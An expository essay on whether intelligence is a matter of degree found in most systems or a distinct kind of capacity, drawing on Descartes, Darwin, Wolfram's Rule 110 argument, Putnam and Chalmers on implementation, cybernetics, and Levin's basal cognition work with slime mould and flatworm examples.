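# Is intelligence a matter of degree found in nearly all systems, or a distinct kind of capacity?

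## What the question asks

Intelligence is, loosely, the capacity to solve problems. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it, but they share no definition of it and disagree about which systems have it. A system here is any bounded physical thing or process whose behaviour one can describe, such as a river, a person or a program. Some writers hold that nearly every system has intelligence to some degree. Others hold that intelligence requires a particular capacity that simpler systems lack altogether. A third group sorts systems into a few bands, much as the Chomsky hierarchy, from linguistics and computer science, sorts formal languages into classes that need different types of machine.

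Six cases are useful to keep in mind. A river runs downhill and flows around most obstacles. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. A slime mould, which has no brain or nerves, creeps over damp leaves and wood and spreads towards food. A crow can learn new ways of getting food, and some species use tools to do it. A person can do both and also fill in a tax return. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

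Of the six, almost everyone considers the person intelligent, and most people say the river is not. The cases between them are harder. Intelligence may increase gradually from one case to the next, or there may be a point below which the cases have none of it. The language model has no obvious place in this order. Consciousness is a separate matter. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system, and one can ask what a crow or a language model can do without deciding whether it is conscious.

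### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as when one cup of tea is hotter than another. They differ in kind when one has a capacity that the other lacks altogether and could not gain by having more of what it already has. Making a kitchen scale precise enough to weigh a single grain of salt would not enable it to measure temperature. Barack and Jaegle (2022) give another example in *Extended Intelligence*. A rock has no potential to play tennis, so it is not an extremely bad tennis player.

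Some differences look like both differences of degree and differences of kind. Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, retells Hegel's favourite example, which was water. Its temperature can vary widely while it stays liquid, but at the freezing or boiling point a small further change turns it into ice or steam. Ice can hold up a skater, but liquid water can't, however deep it is. So by the definition above, ice and water differ in kind, at least in what they can hold up, although only a steady loss of heat separates them.

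Whether a change in quantity produces a new property depends on which quantity changes. Adding more water does not produce rigidity, but cooling it enough does, because cooling changes how the molecules are arranged. Anyone who argues that intelligence must be a matter of degree because brains grew gradually must therefore also assume that no similar rearrangement occurred as they grew. A very large difference in intelligence also does not establish a difference in kind, since it can still be a difference of degree.

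### Descartes and Darwin

The classic argument that intelligence is a distinct kind of capacity comes from Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637). In Part V he grants that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape. But he thought two tests would distinguish a machine in human form from a person. The first is conversation. The machine might cry out when touched in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to reply to whatever people said in its presence, which even the dullest person can do. The second is range. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", of use on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He judged it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life.

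Descartes applied the same tests to animals and concluded that they have no reason at all, not just less than people have. He noted that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not converse, while people born deaf and mute, who lack the usual organs of speech, invent signs to communicate. He did not take some animals' skill at particular jobs as evidence of reason, because the same animals show no skill at many others. He compared them to a clock, which keeps time better than any person can but does so by wheels and weights.

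Descartes gives another, weaker argument in the passage. He observed that speech takes very little reason and that individuals within a species vary. So if apes and parrots differed from us only in degree, the best of them should speak as well as the most backward child. Because they do not, he inferred that they have a soul "of a nature wholly different from ours". But two populations can differ only in degree and still not overlap. The heaviest house cat, for example, weighs less than the lightest healthy adult tiger. The argument also assumes that reason has a single scale with speech at the bottom, and Descartes supported that only by pointing out how easily people speak.

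Darwin took the other side in *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is great, but called it "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a person, yet is filled by countless gradations. He added that if human mental powers had been wholly different in nature from those of animals, we could never have convinced ourselves that they developed gradually.

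Darwin's comparison of gaps is a good answer to anyone who infers a break from the size of a difference alone. It is a weaker argument that there is no break, because a series of small changes can end in something new in kind, as when water freezes. His claim is also narrower than people sometimes take it to be, since he was comparing humans with the higher animals. He thought it hopeless, for the time being, to ask how mental powers first arose in the lowest organisms, and he did not propose extending the scale to nonliving things such as rivers.

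### Two claims that come apart

People who say that intelligence is "a matter of degree" often mean two things at once. The ubiquity claim is that nearly all systems have some intelligence. The gradation claim is that intelligence varies by degree, with no breaks between kinds. One can accept either claim without accepting the other.

| Ubiquity claim | Gradation claim | The six cases on this view |
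|---|---|---|
| True | True | All six have some intelligence. The river has a trace, the person has a great deal, and small differences of amount could connect them. |
| True | False | All six have some intelligence, but they fall into bands, and no amount of what the river has would add up to what the crow has. |
| False | True | The river has none, and perhaps the thermostat has none either. From there intelligence rises from zero without a jump. |
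| False | False | Some of the six have none, and a capacity that they lack altogether separates them from the rest. |

The third row is consistent, because having none of a capacity need not be a difference in kind. Many people have no savings, and others have anything from a penny upwards. The person with nothing is at the bottom of the same scale, and a few coins would move them up it. A capacity that starts at zero and grows in small amounts would work the same way.

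Descartes belongs in the last row. He allowed that some people have more capacity than others, but thought no improvement would give a parrot reason. Darwin's claim fits the first and third rows, because he excluded the simplest systems from it. Barack and Jaegle are harder to place. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and say that any given task requires some minimal potential. Above that minimum, they recognise a spectrum from dismal performance to the best possible. Whether the minimum counts as a break depends on whether small changes could bring a system up to it. Small changes surely could not bring a rock up to the minimum for tennis.

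They also raise a more basic difficulty. On their account, intelligence is particular to tasks and agents are incommensurable, meaning no single scale ranks them. If that is right, "the crow is more intelligent than the language model" means little until somebody names a task, and the six cases cannot be placed on a single gradient.

### Three senses of "intelligent"

Writers use the word "intelligence" in at least three ways, and how many of the six cases have any intelligence depends on which meaning is used. The thermostat is useful for comparing these meanings because its status is different under each one.

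If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, a thermostat has a little of it. It keeps a room near a set temperature, and if somebody opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. One can object that the goal belongs to whoever turned the dial. One can also question whether the thermostat is the right thing to credit, since it would warm nothing without a boiler. Barack and Jaegle make this second point about intelligence in general. They attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, which they compare to a circuit of battery, wire and socket that has a disposition to light bulbs that none of its parts has alone.

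Suppose instead that intelligence is the ability to compute in sophisticated ways. The thermostat compares one reading with one setting and gives one of two outputs. It has a trace of intelligence if every computation counts, but probably none if computation must meet a minimum standard of sophistication.

The usual candidate for such a standard comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an abstract device now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, a finite list of internal states and a finite table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. Such a machine can do any calculation that a person could carry out by following fixed instructions. Turing also showed that one such machine can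 imitate any other, given a description of the other machine on its tape. Universal computation is the ability to carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given a suitable program and enough memory and time. A laptop has this ability, apart from the limit on its memory, but a thermostat lacks it and would still lack it with a finer dial.

This result undercuts Descartes's premise that a mechanism needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. A universal machine uses the same table of rules for every computation, and only the program on the tape changes. This does not show that such a machine can reason, but the variety of things it would have to do is no longer an argument that it cannot.

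In the third sense, intelligence is the ability to learn new skills. The crow has this ability, but the ordinary thermostat doesn't, since it follows the same rule after thirty winters as on its first day. A newer thermostat that adjusts to a household's habits would do slightly better. The language model is harder to classify. The training that gave it its skills is normally over before anyone uses it, but it can often pick up a task from a few examples in a user's text. Whether that counts as learning a skill depends on what "learning" means.

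Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, defend a stricter version of this third sense. They call a pocket calculator capable because it contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but not intelligent, because it cannot draw analogies between those methods and has no simple way to modify them into new ones. A mathematician typically calculates poorly but does "more with less", explaining a growing range of things with a small set of ideas. The thermostat has no intelligence by that standard, and Krakauer and colleagues consider it unproven that language models do.

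Two people can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is slightly intelligent, because they may mean different things by "intelligent". Debating whether intelligence is a matter of degree or a distinct kind of capacity is only worthwhile once they agree on a meaning.

### Why "emergent" does not settle it

Writers on intelligence often call it emergent, but this does not settle whether it is a distinct kind of capacity. In the weak sense, an emergent property is one that a whole has but its parts do not, and that arises from how the parts interact. There is nothing mysterious about this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Emergent Properties* (2025), gives the example of a gas, whose pressure we can explain entirely from its molecules and predict well in advance, although no single molecule has a pressure. Philosophers also speak of strong emergence,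 which Chalmers reserves for facts that nobody could deduce from the lower-level facts even in principle. He thinks that consciousness is the only clear case. The argument over degree and kind does not require intelligence to be emergent in the strong sense.

The weak sense is so broad that, Chalmers complains, even filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposes a narrower definition, on which a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were live at the previous step, and a live cell dies unless two or three were. Some starting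 patterns stay still or blink. For others, such as the five-cell R pentomino, Bedau knew of no way to find out whether they grow for ever except to run them.

Conway also proved that suitable patterns in this game make up a universal Turing machine. A single cell only stores one of two values and cannot run a program, but the whole arrangement can run any program. Universal computation is therefore an emergent property. It is also all or nothing, since a system either can carry out every such computation or cannot. The pressure of a gas is emergent too, but it rises smoothly as the container warms. An emergent property can therefore be either all or nothing or a matter of degree.

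Krakauer and colleagues write that emergence carries "no requirement for discontinuity". On their account, it requires at least a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts its behavior, as when engineers describe water by its bulk flow and ignore the individual molecules. A sudden change such as freezing is one way such a description can become available, but not the only one. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also treats an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older scientific sense. Much of the writing on language models, however, uses the word for jumps in test scores, and those jumps are disputed.

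Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence a "consummate emergent property" but deny that calculators have it, because calculators cannot make analogies or rework their own rules. This is a claim about a missing capacity, and one has to argue for or against it directly.

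## The argument that computation makes intelligence common in nature

The boldest case for the ubiquity claim treats intelligence as sophisticated computation. It comes from Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) and runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to perform sophisticated computations.
2. Systems with very simple rules are already capable of universal computation, so in principle they can run any program.
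3. Almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. Wolfram calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
4. Many natural processes, including the weather, are not obviously simple.
5. Therefore intelligence should turn up all over nature.

The second premise supports the third by removing the usual reason for thinking that sophisticated computation needs something as elaborate as a brain or a laptop. The remaining premises yield the conclusion. Human thought is not obviously simple either, so the Principle implies that thought and the weather are equally sophisticated computations. Wolfram accepts this, calling the fluid dynamics of the weather "just as sophisticated as something like a brain" in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2017). But he asserts the first premise only conditionally, writing that intelligence should be everywhere in so far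 as it has to do with computation of this sort.

### Rule 110

The standard example of a simple rule with large powers is Rule 110. It is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life, but its cells form a single row instead of a grid. Each cell is 0 or 1, and all of them update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight cases:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
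|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. In words, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Every other cell keeps its value. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
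| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 6 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |

At step 3, for example, the middle of the three 1s has a 1 on each side and turns to 0, while the 0 just to the left of the group turns to 1.

Wolfram says that he suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and that his assistant Matthew Cook found the main proof in 1994. The proof, which Cook later published in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, shows that Rule 110 can run any program if somebody sets up the starting row in the right way. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) describes in full how to do this.

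The recipe first converts a Turing machine into a cyclic tag system. This system has a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings that it goes through in rotation. At each step it deletes the first letter of its string. If that letter was Y, it adds the current item on the list to the end. Suppose the string is YN and the list is NY, then Y. The first step deletes the Y and adds NY, leaving NNY. The second step deletes an N and adds nothing, leaving NY. Although cyclic tag systems are simple, they can imitate any Turing machine.

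Cook then translates the tag system into a row of 0s and 1s with three parts. The centre holds the string, an endlessly repeating pattern to the right holds the list, and another to the left supplies a steady stream of pulses that fix new letters in place. Small patterns travel along the row and collide, and the spacing between them distinguishes a Y from an N. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the original Turing machine halts.

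Cook's proof depends on the two endless patterns, so it does not cover the row in the table above, which starts from a single 1. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, a page on a wiki about unusual programming languages, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern.

### One threshold near the bottom

Wolfram's view supports the claim that intelligence is found in nearly all systems but conflicts with the claim that it is a matter of degree. He holds that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, rather than a vast range of levels, and that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches it. Processes below that level just repeat or form regular nested patterns.

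On this view, the thermostat is below the threshold. A turbulent river, a slime mould, a crow and a person are above it, all at the same level. Wolfram's Principle therefore doesn't support the idea that the river has a trace of intelligence and the person a great deal. It also gives no reason to call a person more intelligent than a crow. In the 2017 interview, Wolfram attributes what is particular about our brains to their detailed history, and says there is no "bright line" between what they do and mere computation.

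### From one rule to most of nature

Cook's theorem establishes the second premise, but the third is a conjecture. Wolfram introduces it as a "bold hypothesis" and grants that some aspect of it could turn out to be wrong. The critical essay *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence* points out that it has no formal statement, but also that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. A more serious problem is that "obviously simple" has no precise definition, so if a complicated-looking process turned out to be incapable of universal computation, a defender could say that it had been simple all along.

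The evidence so far is also thin compared with the claim. Wolfram believes that an "overwhelming fraction" of systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are universal. But of the 256 rules of the same type as Rule 110, only Rule 110 has been directly proved universal. The universality of a few close relatives, such as its mirror image, follows from that proof.

Even a proof that every such rule is universal would not show what these systems typically do, because universality concerns what a system could do with the right starting conditions. A laptop with its memory full of random digits would still be universal, but it would probably crash. Wolfram recognises this, and his Principle also claims that even typical simple starting conditions almost always lead to equally sophisticated computation, unless the resulting behaviour is obviously simple. Cook's proof does not support that claim,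 because it depends on an elaborate starting row.

Universality also doesn't guarantee speed. Cook's original construction took exponentially longer than the Turing machine it imitated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found a much faster one, and *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives its running time as at most proportional to *t*³ log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps the Turing machine takes. Ignoring constant factors, a thousand-step calculation could then need about ten billion updates, or ten million for each original step. A crow that took ten million times longer to find food would starve, even though it could in principle compute the same things.

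One result about speed does support Wolfram. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no fast shortcut works for every starting row, even with many processors running in parallel. This simple rule therefore produces behaviour that is hard to predict in a precise sense. But the result concerns the hardest starting rows, and many others may be easy.

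### Who does the computing?

Someone has to translate a problem into a starting row for Rule 110 and read off the answer, so that person may be doing the part that takes intelligence. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) makes these steps explicit by restating Cook's result with an encoder, a decoder and a delay function for the timing. The objection is partly right, because the encoder supplies the program and Rule 110 cannot choose one. But the encoder does not work out the answer. Cook's translation is one fixed procedure for every Turing machine, and he shows how to do it in a time that depends only on the size of the machine's starting set-up, not on how long the machine then runs.

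The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. In the case he described, the encoder does all the computing. If he was right, being a sophisticated computer would not distinguish one object from another, and Wolfram's first premise would make rocks as intelligent as people. This worry applies to Wolfram because he starts from the idea that one can view "any process whatsoever" as a computation.

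Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's surroundings are always affecting it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. An automaton without inputs might alternate between states A and B. If we label every physical state the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other three minutes "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A different set of labels would match the rock to a different automaton.

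Chalmers replies that implementing an automaton depends on what a system *would* do as well as on what it did. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state with no label. If the automaton also has a rule that leads from state C to state D, but C never came up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to that part of the automaton's structure, because Putnam's labels cover only one run.

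This reply needs some repair, as Chalmers admits. A rock that contained a reliable clock, and a dial that stayed wherever somebody set it, would implement every automaton without inputs. He answers that such automata are trivial, because each state can lead to only one other. An automaton with inputs is harder to implement, since the object would have to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. But an object with a dial and a full record of its inputs could still count as implementing any automaton with the same outward behaviour. A device that always outputs zero would then implement a prime-testing automaton that also always outputs zero.

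Chalmers therefore proposes describing a computation's state as a list of separate parts, like the cells of Rule 110, and requiring a distinct region of the object for each part. To fake this, every part would have to record the state of every other part. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. His definition still admits these impossibly large fakes, and requiring distinct regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. He leaves both problems open.

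*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, argues that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on would serve as well as a rock, because the labels only list the steps of the computation. Whoever writes the labels must already know what the automaton does, whereas Cook's encoder does not need to know what the Turing machine will do.

Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually passes through. Whatever this implies about consciousness, it matters little for intelligence as a capacity, because a capacity includes what a system would do in situations that may never arise. For example, a film of a chess game shows every move the winner made,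 but it can't respond to a different move by the opponent.

Chalmers's reply gives Wolfram an answer to the charge that his claim is trivial. Rule 110 meets the stricter standard because its table determines what each cell would do given any neighbours. But the same standard makes Wolfram's claim about nature harder to establish. To show that the weather could run any program, someone would have to specify which arrangement of air counts as the program, and that arrangement would have to survive turbulence long enough to be useful.

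### Why we would not recognise it

Wolfram considers the objection that true intelligence must involve something more than computation, such as learning, adaptation or abstraction. He replies that these also occur in systems nobody calls intelligent. A fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid has a kind of memory, and a fluid flowing around a complicated object adapts to it by minimising the energy it dissipates. He guesses that intelligence has no general definition, and that any workable definition will depend on details specific to humans.

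These comparisons work only because the descriptions are so loose. A riverbed records past flow, but this does not enable the river to do anything new, whereas a crow that learns to open a box can get food it couldn't get before. A definition based on acquiring skills could exclude the river without mentioning humans.

Wolfram also uses his guess to explain why we overlook intelligence in nature. He thinks systems that compute enough are common, but systems whose details are similar enough to ours are hard to find. He compares this with life. We can easily tell living things from nonliving ones, he argues, because everything alive on Earth shares an immense number of chemical and structural details through common descent. We also look for purpose and don't find it. Turbulence in the gas around a star probably soon does more computation than people have done in all of intellectual history,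 but we see no purpose in it like that of a human artifact. Wolfram doesn't think there is a reliable test for purpose, either. If a rule is the simplest one that doubles a number, somebody may have designed it to do so, but it could also have arisen in nature without any purpose.

This answer could mean that the gas is intelligent and we are too parochial to notice. Or it could mean that "intelligent" describes only computation that resembles ours, in which case the gas is not intelligent, and sophisticated computation is common but intelligence is not. Wolfram's text supports both readings. He writes that "when it comes to computation—or intelligence" we are no more sophisticated than many simple programs, but he also says that sophisticated computation is common in systems that show nothing we would normally consider intelligence.

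His later work moves away from the first premise. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram describes brains as turning large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions. He argues that the only general way to find out what many processes will do is to run them step by step, but that they always have some simplifying features, which brains use to skip steps. This ability seems to him "distinctly weaker" than general computation, and he notes that people generally can't run code in their heads. If he is right, brains are intelligent largely because they find ways to avoid long computations, and the enormous amount of computation in the weather is not evidence that the weather is intelligent.

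## Intelligence as reaching goals by varied means

Wolfram now suggests that brains are useful because they avoid long computations. If so, one could judge a system by what it gets done and ignore how much it computes. This approach has roots in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour without asking what the behaving thing was made of or how it worked inside. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

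### Purpose, feedback and prediction

Rosenblueth and colleagues count as behaviour any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that one can detect from outside. They then make a series of divisions, which give five main classes:

| Class | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The energy comes from outside | A thrown stone |
| Active but purposeless | The thing supplies the energy, but has no goal | A clock |
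| Purposeful without feedback | It has a goal, but nothing corrects the movement once it starts | A snake striking at a frog |
| Feedback without prediction | Signals from the goal correct the movement as it happens | An amoeba following a stimulus |
| Feedback with prediction | It heads for where the goal is going to be | A cat chasing a mouse |

The movement of a torpedo that steers towards its target is directed towards a final state, while a clock's is not, even though the clock serves its owner's purposes. By feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues mean negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. If the feedback is badly adjusted, a machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot and swing more and more widely until it misses. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands shake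 more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

Predictions can be of different orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, since it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's, and using a bow and arrow takes a still higher order. A bloodhound following a trail predicts nothing, because a scent gives it information about space but not time.

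The paper reports no difference in kind so far between the behaviour of machines and that of organisms. It suggests that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction while people can reach quite high ones, and that this may partly explain the apparent break between them. This could still be a difference in kind, even though the orders are numbered. If a rat's nervous system cannot combine the inputs that a third-order prediction needs, making its first-order predictions more accurate would not enable it to make third-order ones.

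### The same end by different means

The biologist Michael Levin has built a much broader research programme on similar ideas. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), Levin and the philosopher David Resnik follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. James illustrated this in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn towards a magnet just press against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo climbs or goes round a wall that separates him from Juliet.

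Levin often uses examples of how bodies take shape. In newts, several cells normally join to form the ring around the central hole of a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells abnormally large, a single cell can bend around to form the same structure. The cells reach the same end by a different mechanism.

A fragment cut from the middle of a planarian flatworm normally grows into a worm with one head. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, describe experiments that briefly altered the pattern of voltages across the worm's tissues. The treated worms still looked normal and had one head, but when the experimenters cut them, the pieces grew into two-headed worms, and this continued after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore specifies what the worm will build after an injury, which can differ from the body it has now.

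This work belongs to the field of basal cognition, in which researchers look for learning, memory and decision-making in organisms without brains and study how more complex forms of cognition evolved from these abilities. Levin extends the approach to groups of cells, machines, and hybrids of cells and machines.

He compares these systems by what he calls their cognitive light cone, which is the size, in space and time, of the goals a system can pursue. A thermostat corrects the present temperature of one room, while a person can work towards something that will happen on another continent after their own death. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* plots very different systems on one graph, with one axis for space and one for time. The cone measures the size of a system's goals, not its skill in reaching them, so a political movement that fails to reform a country could have a larger cone than a cat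 that catches every mouse.

The programme accepts the gradation claim but not the full ubiquity claim. Levin and Resnik require at least persistence (continuing to work towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (being able to reach the goal from different starting points and to have it changed). They say a thermostat qualifies but a chunk of granite does not. A river, which they don't discuss, persists and reaches low ground from many starting points, but it has no setting that anyone could change to direct it to high ground. It also gets stuck in any hollow until the hollow fills. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) treats avoiding such traps as part of intelligence.

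### Gradual change and Levin's list

Levin's main argument that intelligence is a matter of degree is that nature and engineering both produce intermediate cases. He argues that no parent without true cognition ever had a child with it, and that engineers can now build hybrids of living cells and robot parts in any proportion. He asks how many living cells a robot would need before it had real preferences, and concludes that there is no such threshold.

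But as with Darwin's gradations, a series of small steps can still contain a break. If you removed a laptop's components one at a time, it would at some point lose the capacity for universal computation, even if nobody could easily tell at which step.

Levin and Resnik also list 26 characteristics of intelligence, beginning with persistence and plasticity and ending with metacognition and morality. Roughly, the more of these an agent has, the more intelligent it is. But a long list can make intelligence look more gradual than it is. Each characteristic could be something that a system either has or lacks, in which case intelligence would increase in discrete steps. Language, for instance, is on the list, and whether it comes in degrees is disputed.

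### Letting the tools decide

Levin thinks that only experiments can determine how much mind to ascribe to a particular system. He arranges systems by "persuadability", meaning the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently. You have to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does. You can give a thermostat a new target, and it will adjust the temperature itself. You can train a dog with rewards, and you can sometimes change a person's behaviour with an argument.

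His best example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Nobody can yet get it to do this by reading and controlling its neurons individually, but people can train it, as they have trained animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. Training works because the pigeon can learn, and so makes most of the necessary changes in its brain itself.

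The rule can also count against ascribing a mind. Levin denies that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of what the flask knows would predict its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics. The same reasoning would presumably count against ascribing a mind to the river, since hydraulics predicts its behaviour well.

*There's Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, since either mistake makes dealing with the system less effective. That seems right as a general warning, though the harm will vary. To show what a low estimate could lead researchers to miss, Levin and Resnik cite an experiment in which a 24-hour stimulus set off a year and a half of leg regrowth. Researchers who assumed they had to direct every cell might never have tried it.

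### How much search a system avoids

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to turn this approach into a number, one of several proposed measures meant to apply to any system. They start from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who treated problem-solving as a search through possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem by five things:

- the states the system could be in, including its starting states and goal states;
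- the moves that take it from one state to another, each with a cost;
- the constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves;
- an evaluation, which scores states as better or worse;
- a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system looks.

They then compare the system with a blind searcher, which picks at random among the same possible moves. If *B* is the average cost for the blind searcher to reach a goal state and *A* is the average cost for the system, its search efficiency is

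*K* = log₁₀(*B* / *A*).

A system that does no better than blind search has a *K* of 0. Each additional point multiplies efficiency by ten, so a system with a *K* of 3 is a thousand times as efficient as blind search.

Their first case is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that follows chemical gradients. In their example, it has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. A cell that wanders at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the time for a cell following a gradient at about 100 seconds. Random wandering therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, which gives a *K* of about 2.2 to 2.3.

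Another common formula for random movement halves the blind searcher's time, which lowers *K* by only 0.3. The 100 seconds looks optimistic, since it implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute and these cells usually move at closer to 10. At that speed *K* would be about 1.5. But the formula estimates how long it takes to wander 100 micrometres in any direction, and finding one small patch of food would take longer, which would raise *K*. The amoeba clearly beats chance, but *K* is only a rough estimate of how much.

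In the second case, barium chloride destroys the heads of most planarians within 72 hours. If the worms stay in it, by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 of the worm's roughly 138,000 gene sequences are more or less active in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

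Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but it depends heavily on the number ten, which they assume. Repeating their calculation with other numbers gives:

| Genes that must change together | *K* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |

If the right two genes were enough, the worm would do barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a billion combinations worked, *K* would fall by about 9.

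Blind search is also easy to beat. Someone trying combinations blindly on a lock with ten dials, each with ten digits, might need ten billion attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a very simple procedure opens the lock in at most a hundred attempts, which gives a *K* of about 8. The worm's cells may similarly get feedback on partial success, in which case the high score would partly reflect how much feedback the problem provides.

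Another difficulty is that the formula doesn't specify what counts as a constraint and what counts as the system's own contribution. Water reaches the bottom of a valley much faster than a random walk over the same ground would. The river's *K* is well above zero if gravity is part of how it "searches", but low if gravity is a constraint that rules out uphill moves. One could equally treat the amoeba's chemical receptors as a constraint on how it moves, which would reduce its *K* too.

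Chis-Ciure and Levin recognise much of this. They say that *K* is only as good as its baseline, and that it is useful because it makes people state their assumptions. But they also hope to compare amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on one axis, and the two worked cases do not yet support such a comparison. The difference between 2 and 21 depends more on the two problems than on how intelligent a flatworm is compared with an amoeba.

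### Slime moulds and self-sorting numbers

Experiments with simple systems give better evidence than these estimates. The best-known experiments use the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei that can spread over an area larger than a hand. In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) put pieces of it throughout a small maze, where they grew and merged until they filled every corridor. The researchers then placed food at two points connected by four possible routes. Over several hours the slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes, usually leaving one thick tube along the shortest path or one nearly as short. When two routes differed in length by only about 2 per cent, it might keep either.

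Nakagaki and colleagues concluded from a slime mould's behaviour in a maze that a cell can have a primitive intelligence. Unlike a rat, the slime mould occupied every route from the start and only had to abandon the worse ones. Later models explain this by a local rule that tubes carrying more fluid widen and the others shrink. Levin would not see this physical mechanism as an objection to calling the slime mould intelligent, since he expects every intelligent system to have one. The result fits James's definition reasonably well, because the slime mould connects its food sources efficiently by whatever route the maze allows.

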